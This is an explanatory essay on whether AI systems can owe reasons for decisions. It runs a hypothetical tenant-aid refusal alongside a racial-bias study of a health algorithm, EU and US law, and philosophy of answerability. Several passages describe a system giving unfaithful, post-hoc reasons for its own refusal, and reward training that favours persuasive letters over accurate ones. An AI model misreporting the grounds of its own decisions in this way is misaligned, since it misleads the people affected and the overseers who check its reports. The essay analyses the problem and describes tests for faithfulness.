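# Can an AI system owe reasons, and should reason-giving be a training target?

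## How does justifying a decision differ from explaining it?

Giving reasons for a decision means stating the considerations that count in its favour, usually to someone the decision affects. Courts, welfare offices, doctors and employers do this routinely, and people who lose out by a decision tend to expect it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make or help make many such decisions, and some can write fluent reasons for almost anything. Philosophers who study responsibility and researchers who train AI systems therefore both face the questions of whether a machine can owe anyone reasons and whether developers should train machines to give them. Both questions depend on an older distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it.

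Suppose an AI system decides applications to a city fund for tenants who are close to losing their homes. Dana, who is two months behind on her rent, applies. The system refuses her and drafts the letter the city sends, which gives only one reason, that her income is over the limit. Dana calls the housing office and asks why.

### Three replies to Dana

An engineer could reply by describing how the system produced the refusal. It converted Dana's form and payroll records into numbers and ran them through a model that developers had fitted to several years of past cases. This is an explanation, an account of what caused a decision. The engineer could add detail about individual calculations and the choice of training data. Even if all of it is true, Dana still won't know whether the city treated her properly.

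A caseworker who knew the system well might give a narrower answer and name the consideration that led it to refuse, such as Dana's income or her two previous applications. That consideration is the operative reason, the one that in fact moved the decider, whether human or machine. Most philosophers call this the "motivating reason". As Singh notes in *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons*, "operative reason" is the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's term.

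The head of the housing office could defend the refusal itself rather than describe how the system works. The fund is small, the council set an income limit so that the money would reach the poorest households, and Dana earns more than the limit. This is a justification, an account of the normative reasons that make a decision right or acceptable. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a decision, whether or not the decider noticed it.

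The same consideration can be both an operative and a normative reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour and may also be her reason for introducing it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband owns a company that sells low-sugar drinks. The tax would benefit children just as much, so the reason in its favour would still hold, but we would think less of the minister.

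Causes and operative reasons can differ too, even in people. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful, and his believing it explains the killing. What he acts on, as he sees things, is her infidelity, which never happened. Nothing justifies what he does. Dana's refusal could have the same structure. Suppose that a payroll database counted a one-off back payment as regular monthly pay. The faulty record explains the refusal, while the consideration that moved the system was that her income exceeded the limit, which is false. (Some philosophers would call this a merely apparent reason, on the ground that only facts can be reasons.)

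In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) use the word "reason" in a deliberately thin sense. A system's motivating reasons are the pieces of information that play a certain role in determining its output, and the system need not be aware of them. An image classifier that labels a picture "wolf" because there is snow in it has a reason in this sense, though a bad one. They concede that the caseworker's kind of reply will sometimes be unavailable. A system may have learned its task without any process that involves separate considerations, or the considerations may be scattered across a network in a form nobody can read, or they may be too complicated for a person to grasp. They answer that the reasons people give for human actions are also rough approximations of something more complex, and are still useful.

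### One letter, several stories behind it

The wording of Dana's letter could stay the same while the facts behind it varied. In the best case, her income is over the limit, the system refused her for that reason, and the limit is fair. The letter then gives the actual reason for the refusal, and that reason is a good one.

Now suppose that the earlier applications caused the refusal, and that the system added the sentence about income because refusal letters usually contain one. Dana's income is still over the limit, so the sentence is true and gives a genuine ground for refusing her. It is also a post-hoc rationalisation, meaning a justification composed after the decision that does not report the operative reason. A rationalisation can be true, and even a strong defence of the decision. This one will harm Dana if her employer cuts her hours next month and her pay drops below the limit,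 because she will reasonably expect a different result and the system will refuse her again.

With the faulty payroll record, by contrast, the letter reports exactly what led the system to refuse Dana, but it does not support the refusal, because her true income is under the limit. Singh distinguishes two ways in which an operative reason can fail to be a normative one. In his first example, Koah meets a mountain lion on a hike and decides to fight it because he knows that mountain lions are dangerous. His reason is a fact, but it does not favour fighting. In the second, Alice takes an allergy tablet because she thinks she is having an allergic reaction. An allergic reaction would favour taking the tablet, but she isn't having one. A system that turns Dana down for having applied before makes Koah's mistake, at least if nothing in the purpose of the fund makes earlier applications relevant.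 A system that turns her down because it misread her payslip makes the same mistake as Alice.

Normative reasons can also exist where nobody has noticed them. Suppose a charity paid off Dana's arrears on the morning of the decision. That is a reason not to pay them again, even though it influenced no one and the decision letter doesn't mention it. Philosophers disagree about how much weight such unknown facts should carry. In Judith Thomson's standard example, you flip a light switch at home and, through a coincidence no one could have foreseen, badly burn your neighbour. Some hold that a fact bears on what you ought to do only if you know it or could have known it. Others accept two verdicts, one relative to all the facts and one relative to the facts you had. The second position suits offices that work from files. If Dana lost her job the day before the decision, the refusal may be reasonable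 given the file but wrong given all the facts, and an official who defends it should make clear which basis he is using.

A single good reason seldom settles a case. Dana earns more than the limit, which counts against helping her, but she is about to be homeless, which counts in favour. A justification has to show how such considerations weigh against each other. Other facts cancel a reason that would otherwise count, and Baum and colleagues call these disablers. If the council waives the income limit for any tenant with an eviction date, then Dana's eviction date makes her income irrelevant rather than outweighing it. She can therefore argue that the city has the figure wrong, or accept the figure and deny that it counts the way the city says it does.

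### Spending as a stand-in for sickness

A well-known case from American health care shows how far explaining a decision can differ from justifying it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that helps health systems choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the extra care, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th.

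The researchers had unusual access to the algorithm's inputs, its outputs and the quantity it was built to predict. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but excluding race, to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year. It predicted cost well for both groups the researchers compared, so someone who checked it only against that objective would have found little wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995.

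Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The cause lay outside the software. Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so they looked healthier than they were. The researchers attributed the lower spending to barriers that keep poorer patients from getting care and to the way the health system treats Black patients, among other things. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients the hospital would enrol automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

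An engineer could have shown a patient who missed the cut every step from her insurance claims to her score. That would have been a complete explanation, but it would not have answered the obvious complaint that people who were likely to cost more had gone ahead of people who were sicker. One possible justification is that the programme exists partly to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call the choice to predict costs reasonable on that ground. But this is an argument about what the programme is for, and someone has to make and defend it, because inspecting the algorithm cannot supply it. Judged by the algorithm's stated goal of finding patients with complex health needs, the allocations had no adequate defence.

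Explanation did help with repairs, because the researchers knew what the algorithm predicted and therefore what to change. In the manufacturer's national data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer replaced predicted cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, and kept the rest of the design. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

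In a further experiment, the researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. All three performed reasonably well, yet the Black share of the highest-risk group ranged from 14.1% for the algorithm that predicted total cost to 26.7% for the one that predicted chronic conditions. This seemingly technical choice largely decided who got help. Dana's city faced a similar choice. It could have had its system imitate past caseworkers' decisions or predict which tenants would keep their homes if they got the money, and those two systems would not have helped the same people.

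### A system that writes its own reasons

The hospital algorithm produced a score, and staff did any talking. Dana's system writes letters because it runs on a language model, a program that continues text. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is roughly a word or part of a word. It then picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. It computes the probabilities with a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by having the network predict each next token in an enormous quantity of human writing, and adjusting them to make the correct token more likely. Because human writing, including refusal letters, is full of reasons, the model can give a plausible reason for refusing Dana whatever caused the refusal.

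Developers then usually train the model further by reward. The model produces several responses to the same request, and a person, an automatic check or a second model scores them. Over many rounds, the training procedure adjusts the numbers in the network to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. A training target is a property that the training process rewards or teaches, rather than one that developers only measure. Suppose the city's contractor had rewarded letters that staff rated clear and convincing. The training would have rewarded accuracy about the system's own decisions only when staff could tell an accurate letter from a persuasive one, and on most days they would have had nothing to check the letters against.

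Many models also write out some reasoning before they answer, which researchers call the chain of thought. This text can change the answer, because the model computes each new token from all the text before it. But a lot of computation happens inside the network between one token and the next and never appears as text. Dana's system could write four lines comparing her income with the limit and still refuse her because of her earlier applications.

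Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason reports the operative reason, and researchers have begun to measure it. Baum and colleagues make a similar demand of good explanations, which may leave out minor considerations but must cite information that actually contributed to the output and must not confabulate. One way to check faithfulness is a counterfactual test, which changes one fact in a case to see whether the decision changes as the stated reason implies. In Dana's case, we could lower the income in her file to just under the limit, leave everything else alone and run the application again. If the system still refuses her, that is evidence that the letter is unfaithful, but not proof, since her income and her earlier applications might each have been enough for a refusal. Even a letter that passed every such test could faithfully report a reason that no one should have acted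 on.

It makes sense to ask someone to justify a cruel remark, but not to justify her height. The philosopher Angela Smith (2012) gives this example in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, where she observes that "Why are you so short?" could at most be a request for an explanation. To be answerable, in philosophers' terms, is to be open to a demand for justifying reasons, and whether an AI system can ever be answerable is disputed. Dana wants a justification. Does the system owe it to her, or do the people who built and deployed it, and what should they have trained it to do?

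## Are people owed reasons for decisions that affect them?

A man who turns down a second date owes nobody a reason, and a woman may leave her savings to one cousin rather than another without saying why. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, sets aside some such choices because the chooser is rightly sovereign over them. But most people would say that Dana can demand reasons for the city's refusal. Philosophers who agree with that still disagree about what grounds the duty to give reasons, and the ground determines who may ask, what they may ask for and which deciders have to answer. They call the subject the "right to explanation", although several mainly want justifications.

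### A say in the rules

*The Justification of Basic Rights* (Forst 2017) gives the most demanding answer. It begins with Kant's idea that respecting a person means refusing to subject her to rules that nobody could justify to her as an equal. If some members of a political order have no part in settling the rules that bind them, others dominate them, even if those others treat them kindly. Each member therefore has a basic right to justification, which is a claim to be an equal co-author of the rules that bind her. Those rules must rest on reasons that hold reciprocally and generally, meaning for everyone the rules affect.

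Reciprocity means that nobody may claim for himself what he denies to others, or project his own values or needs onto other people and then claim to speak for their true interests. The council could not defend refusing Dana by saying that hardship will teach her thrift, if thrift is the councillors' ideal and not hers.

Besch (2020), in *Forst on Reciprocity of Reasons*, argues that nobody can apply Forst's test. Suppose that a rule fails whenever someone it affects cannot accept it from his actual standpoint. A husband who believes he may force his wife to have sex could then veto the law against marital rape. The rest of us could veto the opposite law, so neither would stand. Forst avoids this by counting only reasonable rejections, but he spells out "reasonably" as "reciprocally and generally". The husband's objection would then be reasonable only if it rested on reasons that nobody could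 reasonably reject. To check that, we would have to judge whether the objections to his reasons are themselves reasonable, and so on without end.

Forst's best reply is that part of his test needs no such chain. The husband claims a power over his wife that he would never grant her over him, and we can see this by comparing the two claims. Besch sees no problem with this part of reciprocity. But Dana and a poorer tenant who is not yet in arrears can both pass this test, since each can claim priority for their own kind of hardship while allowing the same claim to anyone in the same position. Besch concludes that we must first decide, on other moral grounds, how much influence each person should have. Forst holds that a procedure yields only as much moral authority as we put into it, and he puts in the equal standing of persons. That gives the theory a starting point, but it doesn't determine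 how a council should rank two tenants.

### What Dana could do with reasons

Other arguments start from what people use reasons for. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, treats a right as a limit on decision-makers that protects a weighty and widespread interest from a standing threat, at a tolerable burden. The interest here is informed self-advocacy, which includes the abilities to have a say in the rules, to plan so as to meet them, and to contest mistakes and unfairness. People need these abilities most in institutions that are hierarchical and hard to avoid, where officials control other people's prospects and know far more about the rules than the people below them. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can neither obey the law nor appeal, because nobody will tell him what the law is. Opaque algorithms put ordinary applicants in a similar position, and giving them reasons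 is the remedy. Vredenburgh then tests whether the burden is acceptable by the contractualist standard of whether anyone could reasonably reject the arrangement.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need reasons, not just evidence that something has gone wrong, though evidence is easier to supply. Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for a string of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. The applications all involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. This evidence led to a discrimination complaint because Behm's father was a retired lawyer who knew what to do with it. Most applicants don't have that kind of help, and unless someone tells them why the employer thinks a test score matters, they can't see that it might be a bad reason to reject them.

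A related argument, about planning in general, is that a person needs certain knowledge to act on her own reasons. If she lacks knowledge that bears on something central to her life, and an identifiable person or body has it or ought to have it, then withholding it damages her ability to run her life, somewhat as a lie would. Dana has to decide this week whether to appeal, borrow from her sister or give up the flat, and she can't choose sensibly without knowing why her application was refused. The argument applies equally to human deciders, since a housing officer who refuses her without explanation leaves her just as badly placed as a machine would.

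Both arguments value reasons for their usefulness, so they weaken when reasons would be of no use. Suppose Dana has already moved in with her sister in another city and will never apply again. She might still feel that the council owes her an answer. Forst can make sense of that feeling more easily, because on his view the council owes her one as an equal, whatever she goes on to do.

### Citizens and customers

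Lazar argues that many people can demand reasons for decisions that don't affect them. AI lets a few people shape the lives of many others who cannot shape theirs in return. Good results are not usually enough to make such power permissible. Its holders must also keep within limits and follow fair procedures, and the community must have authorised them. Both requirements depend on publicity, because a community cannot hold officials to rules without a way to check whether they follow them, and it cannot authorise much without knowing what it is authorising.

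Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables by a secret computer draw and keeps no record. When one of them orders you to pick up rubbish, you can't tell him from a stranger with no official role, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him authority. Officials must therefore be able to explain their decision systems to a reasonably competent citizen. It would not be enough for the head of the housing office to prove that refusing Dana was right, because we would still not know who set the income limit or whether the contractor changed it while turning it into software.

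Lazar's argument fits outsiders less well. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups, and would revoke the visas of students the tool identified. Pamuk writes in *Beyond Transparency* that observers reported 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half, and that the students saw no evidence or grounds. Lazar says that governments owe explanations partly to the people whose freedom a system constrains but primarily to the political community, which here means American citizens. Forst's essay covers only recognised members of a society and leaves open who should count as one. The students' complaint is easier to state in Vredenburgh's terms: they cannot avoid the institution, and they need to be able to correct its mistakes.

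Companies usually have our consent, at least on paper. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, build an argument on this:

1. A customer's consent is worth little unless she knows roughly what she is agreeing to. A firm that runs a learning system cannot fully tell her in advance, because neither of them can foresee what the system will infer from her data.
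2. Her consent is therefore partly an act of trust, which the firm invites when it asks for her agreement, much as a person who makes a promise invites trust.
3. Reasonable trust needs evidence, and a firm's readiness to explain itself afterwards supplies evidence of a kind that nothing else does.

They derive two duties. The firm owes a remedial explanation to anyone its system harms or wrongs, and an updating explanation to any user who wants to decide whether to keep trusting the firm. The first duty would mean little without the second, because a user may not otherwise discover that the firm has wronged her. One of their examples is the Apple Card, which in 2019 gave David Hansson a credit limit twenty times that of his wife Jamie, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm.

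Kim and Routledge concede that the right loses much of its justification when the decider doesn't need consent. Their argument therefore applies better to the card issuer than to the housing office, since a city doesn't need Dana's permission to apply its income limit, and a tenant facing eviction can't take her business elsewhere.

### The sceptics

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of decisions that affect them. They consider a right to reasons for a single bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason (roughly, the idea that laws must rest on grounds citizens can share), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to obtain or a poor way to get what we wanted from it. They also argue that defenders of the right apply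 a double standard by demanding more justification for certain automated decisions than for others in similar areas of social and scientific policy. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, also doubts that anyone can get the desired explanations from automated systems, and proposes judging the systems by their outcomes. The hospital algorithm case supports her view. The researchers found the bias by comparing patients with one another, which no patient could have done from an explanation of their own score.

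Outcome checks would help Dana less if the payroll database had overstated her income. An auditor reviewing thousands of files would see that her recorded income was above the limit and that she was refused, as the rules require. Dana is probably the only person who could spot the error, and only if someone tells her which income figure the system used. The rarity of such cases is a weak objection, since nobody can identify them in advance, and we do not limit fair trials to defendants who turn out to be innocent. The objection that reasons are unnecessary is stronger where a good appeals process exists. But as Vredenburgh points out, an appeals process does little for people who cannot tell whether they should appeal. She can also answer the objection that a right to reasons holds AI to a double standard, because the right she defends applies to human bureaucracies too.

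A right to explanation may be unattainable for complex models. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, notes that the usual methods for explaining such models only approximate what the model did, and become less reliable as models grow. He would restrict fully automated decisions to models simple enough to read. Vredenburgh would accept less than a full account of the model. A decider could state the high-level rules the system follows, even if they are only approximately true of it. But she would forbid a process that hands out serious harms or entitlements if nobody can learn how to meet its rules.

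In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz argue that reasons help with self-advocacy only if they are reliable, meaning that they track the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check them. In some fields, however, the decider has to discover the right criteria and cannot set them beforehand. An editor choosing among first novels, for example, would probably choose worse if she could use only grounds that she can state and a stranger can check. Cordasco and Véliz argue that AI systems face a similar trade-off, so a general duty to give full reasons would make decisions worse. They conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right, although legality, fairness and trust can still require full reasons in particular settings.

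This is a good objection to a universal right, but it barely applies to Dana's case, because the council set the income limit itself and did not have to discover it. Accuracy is also of little use if the system predicts the wrong thing, as the hospital algorithm did. Lazar accepts that a patient may sensibly prefer a treatment that works but can't be explained to one that can be explained but works less well. In medicine, though, we can test accuracy in trials, and doctors mostly want what their patients want. A welfare office that predicts who deserves help often has neither advantage.

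Another reply is to change what the AI does. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) recommends avoiding systems that largely replace the decider and leave people to check outputs. An opaque system could still support the work in other ways, while a person makes the decision and can explain it.

### The single refusal or the whole scheme

Suppose Dana's letter said that she would have qualified if she had earned $40 a week less. Such counterfactual explanations are popular because they are easy to produce, easy to read and directly useful. Pamuk objects that they increase the state's power over the people it helps. Recipients learn what to change but not why it should matter, so they can follow or ignore the advice but can't dispute it. Dana might drop a shift to get under the limit without ever learning whether the limit was sensible. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents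 to move house or start mental health treatment if they want to keep their child. The parents would have little choice but to comply, even if the recommendation made no sense to them.

Pamuk wants a system-level justification, meaning a defence of how the whole scheme distributes benefits and burdens, given in terms the public can follow and judged by standards that citizens settle politically. It should also make clear who is responsible. Citizens could then challenge the scheme together instead of each adapting to it alone, as counterfactual explanations encourage them to do. Pamuk argues that publishing every technical detail of the model would not help much either, because it would mainly empower the specialists who can read the details.

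Vredenburgh reaches a similar conclusion by considering costs. Explaining every decision individually would be too expensive, so deciders owe people the relevant rules, the main reasons for those rules, general information about what tends to lead to success, and free expert help. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received "failure to cooperate" notices and no longer had a caseworker they could call to ask which document was missing.

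Her best evidence that general rules can help individuals comes from Australia, where an automated system wrongly accused welfare recipients of owing money. The system spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so it credited seasonal workers with earnings in fortnights when they had none. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct their debts without being told how the system had handled their own cases. But they already knew their own earnings, which were the facts they needed. Dana also knows what she earned, but she doesn't know what figure is in her file. She needs the rule, the reasons for it and the facts about her that the system used. The city can provide those facts with almost no effort, and without them the payroll error stays hidden.

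### Which reasons seem fair

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested how different kinds of reasons affect people who read official decisions. Their online experiment had 4,250 participants, matched to the German population by age, gender and education. Each participant read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place and a graduate applying for a master's course. Some participants saw decisions signed by a human official, while others read that the process was entirely automated.

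The researchers also varied the reasons. One version included no reasons, another stated only that the authority had followed the applicable regulations, and a third gave the general criteria. The last two added details of the individual case, either the cause of the decision (no places were free at the centres the mother had chosen) or a counterfactual (she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away). Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the applicant's treatment on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

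People rated human decisions as fairer than automated ones in every version, but the gap was smaller when the decision came with individual reasons. It was more than 0.47 points in each of the three versions without individual reasons, 0.17 with a causal reason and 0.21 with a counterfactual one. Individual reasons raised the ratings of both human and automated decisions, but raised those of automated decisions more. Compared with giving no reasons, a causal reason added about 1.2 points for automated decisions and 0.8 for human ones. For the master's course, the gap was only 0.06 points with a causal reason and 0.08 with a counterfactual one, while for daycare it remained statistically clear at 0.26 and 0.36.

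The sample was large and the pattern fairly consistent, but the participants were judging letters to strangers, and the researchers had written the reasons. Nobody could check whether a reason was true. A false reason of the same kind would presumably have been rated just as highly, and even the empty reference to regulations raised overall ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points. So the results give governments a motive to provide individual reasons, but they don't show that people who receive such reasons are better protected.

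### What the law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows them only on certain grounds, such as a contract, a law or explicit consent, and with safeguards that generally include a way to contest the result. Article 15 lets people subject to such decisions request "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars long disputed what this phrase covers. Kim and Routledge report that some read the regulation as requiring only a general description before any decision, while others read it as giving people a right to reasons afterwards.

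The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the dispute on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach that result from the personal data. Handing over a formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to say how different data would have changed the result, which is the kind of counterfactual that Pamuk considers inadequate. A firm that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

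Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because it does not require the decision to be solely automated. It covers most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, including deciding who gets public benefits. Someone seriously affected by such a decision may obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026, but lawmakers amended it that summer. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that most of the listed high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties on high-risk systems, so it is arguable whether the delay applies to it. In December 2026, a European tenant in Dana's position would be unwise to rely on Article 86, and could more safely invoke the GDPR if no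 official had a real part in the refusal.

In the United States, the best-known duty to give reasons concerns credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns someone down to disclose specific reasons, which Vredenburgh cites as the "principal reasons" for the decision. Under the official commentary on the rules, these must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but the lender can list a factor such as "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. Emergency rent aid isn't credit, so Dana could not use this law even in the United States.

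These provisions mostly entitle people to an explanation of a decision or to the reasons it was based on. None of them requires the decider to defend the rule behind the decision. A city could satisfy the GDPR by telling Dana exactly how its system used her income, without arguing that the income limit is fair. She would have to go to the council, which set the limit, for that argument.

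## Can an AI system owe reasons, or only the people behind it?

Councillors chose the income limit, so Dana can sensibly ask them to defend it. But the system, not a councillor or official, decided her case. If the housing office lets tenants question the system, it will reply within seconds, at any length she likes. That reply might fulfil an obligation of the system's own, one of the city's, or none. The answer depends on what makes anyone answerable, which philosophers disagreed about long before language models existed.

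### What makes someone answerable

Smith argues that people are answerable for whatever reflects their evaluative judgments, meaning their view of what counts as a reason for what. This covers much more than deliberate acts. If you never notice that a colleague is struggling, your failure to notice may show how little her troubles matter to you, and she can ask you to defend it. You can be answerable without having thought about your reasons or remembering them, as long as you had some and others can reasonably expect you to defend them. Being answerable doesn't mean you are at fault, since blame is appropriate only if what you did broke a moral norm.

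Smith was replying to David Shoemaker, who in 2011 divided responsibility into three kinds. A trait or feeling is attributable to me if it expresses who I am, even if I have no reasons for it. I am answerable for something if others can ask for the reasons I took to justify it. I am accountable if others may sanction me, with anger or something worse, for flouting the demands of our relationship. Shoemaker's example of attributability is a serial killer's mother who thinks her son is worthless but can't stop caring about him. He considers it pointless to ask her to justify caring. Smith doubts that she lacks reasons, because a mother who had given the boy up at birth would probably not feel this way. This suggests that their shared history serves as a reason.

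Shoemaker describes two versions of a marriage to separate answerability from accountability. In one, George buys Martha carnations every anniversary, though she dislikes them, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, she discovers his affairs and swings a golf club at him. Smith replies that George is answerable in the same sense in both versions, and the only difference is that he did something worse in the second. This seems right about George. But George is an adult who can both explain himself and suffer for what he did, so we can't learn from his case whether something else could do only one of these.

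In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener drops the requirement of an evaluative judgment. He proposes that it is enough to have caused or contributed to a harm while having a duty to guard against harms of that type. His main case is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who takes every care but kills a child through bad luck. The death reflects no judgment of the driver's, so Shoemaker says the driver is not answerable for it. Kiener thinks the parents may demand an account of what happened and what precautions the driver took, even if they already know he was blameless. In Kiener's view, the driver would wrong them by telling them that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability, because it requires no fault.

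Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason we fail to satisfy still has a claim on us. A father who should have taken his children to the beach today but didn't has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. In the same way, a driver who had a duty to prevent collisions and failed must do the next best thing, which includes answering the parents. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of our reactions, not as a proof. Another explanation is that the driver owes the parents compassion, and that silence would be cruel. The driver's answer would also contain little justification, since "I did my best" does not justify a child's death, and Kiener allows that an acknowledgement or apology may sometimes be enough. His account makes more people answerable partly because it requires less of an answer.

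Dana's system raises a different question on each account. Smith would ask whether the refusal reflects the system's own judgment about what matters. Shoemaker's division allows for a system that answers for its reasons even though nobody could sensibly punish it. On Kiener's account, the system plainly contributed to the refusal, but it is unclear whether software can have duties. The ability to produce an answer does not make the system answerable on any of these accounts. Kiener also cites Hubbs's *Answerability without Answers* for the converse point that someone can be answerable without having an answer to give.

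### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine cannot even make a claim, let alone defend one. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of language, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To assert something is to undertake a commitment. The speaker becomes responsible for defending the claim with reasons and for accepting what follows from it.
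2. Only an agent that others can hold responsible can undertake a commitment.
3. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does.
4. Machines therefore assert nothing, and their outputs give us reasons for belief or action only when a person accepts responsibility for them.

The first premise is plausible. In Brandom's example, someone who says that an object is made wholly of copper is also committed to the claims that it conducts electricity and is not aluminium. The commitments extend to action, so a two-year-old who walks in and announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't try to grab a toy and flee, has not grasped what the words mean. Official letters are a good example of such commitments. When the city tells Dana that her income was too high, it commits itself to looking again if the figure is wrong and to treating other applicants by the same rule. If the sentence committed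 nobody to these things, she could do very little with it.

Sparrow and Flenady remark that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured but cannot stop when a light turns red. This point is weaker now that developers build agents on such models. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes these agents as systems that plan, use tools and act with little supervision. Dana's system also acts, since it withholds the money. The argument therefore has to rest on responsibility rather than on the claim that AI systems can talk but not act.

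The conclusion is too strong if it means that a machine's output is worthless until someone vouches for it. Brandom himself allows that if a parrot reliably squawks "That is red" at red things, we can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as we would from a light sensor. Sparrow and Flenady accept this, but hold that whoever draws the inference is responsible for it. Dana could likewise treat the letter as fairly good evidence of what is in her file. If the system argues for helping the poorest households first, she can judge the argument without trusting the system at all, as a reader can check a proof without knowing who wrote it. But she does need someone to take responsibility for claims she can't check and for promises about how the city will treat her.

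Several philosophers have resisted the second premise by looking for something short of full assertion that a machine could do. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, considers three proposals. The first is that a chatbot speaks as a proxy, as a press officer speaks for a minister. Sambrotta rejects it because in typical conversations the chatbot isn't speaking for any identifiable person. That is a fair point about many chatbots, but Dana's letter has the city's name at the top, so the system that wrote it could be speaking for the city.

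The second proposal compares language models to small children, who are partway to being able to assert things. Sambrotta replies that children partly grasp the norms of inference, while models have only learned which words tend to follow which. This is a poor description of models that developers have also trained by reward, because a reward can favour valid arguments over equally fluent invalid ones. The comparison with children also suggests that responsibility comes in degrees. We hold a six-year-old responsible for only some things, but she can still make assertions, such as telling us that the bath is overflowing.

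Sambrotta prefers the third proposal, that users engage in a kind of make-believe, treating the outputs as if a responsible agent had asserted them. This may be true of someone chatting to a companion app, but Dana is not pretending when she reads that she will get no money. The letter affects her because the city will act on it.

The argument depends most on the third premise. Sparrow and Flenady cite a near-consensus for it among philosophers, though their reasons differ. Some say that machines have no mental states, and others that they are only tools. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about language models and leaves responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions. Gogoshin (2021) disagrees in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, arguing that our actual practices of holding one another responsible require a much less demanding kind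 of agency than philosophers suppose, and that some rule-abiding robots could have it.

The argument may also equivocate on "responsibility". Much of the consensus concerns blame and punishment, while the second premise requires only an agent that can answer a challenge. The argument would fail if Shoemaker is right that these are separate kinds of responsibility, because a machine could then be unfit for punishment and still able to undertake commitments. It avoids this problem if Smith is right that there is only one kind.

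Brandom's theory creates a further difficulty for the third premise. In his theory, as *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes it, commitments and entitlements are social achievements that depend on people assessing one another. In Brandom's example, I count as a good chess player only if people whose judgment of chess I respect accept me as one. Whether a machine can be responsible would then depend on how we come to treat it as well as on how it works. But this recognition has to be mutual. The system would have to treat Dana as someone entitled to challenge it and withdraw its claim when her challenge was good, rather than reply courteously and maintain the refusal whatever she says.

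### Remorse and the company

Sparrow and Flenady give their own reason for denying that machines are responsible, although they say their main argument does not need it. They claim that to hold something responsible, we must be able to conceive of it feeling remorse and of us punishing it. We must also be able to imagine feeling remorse ourselves for having blamed it unjustly. They argue that we use people's faces and voices to tell remorse from mere irritation at the consequences. Machines lack expressive bodies, so we could not draw that distinction for them, and it is unclear what it would mean to say that something resembling a filing cabinet felt remorse.

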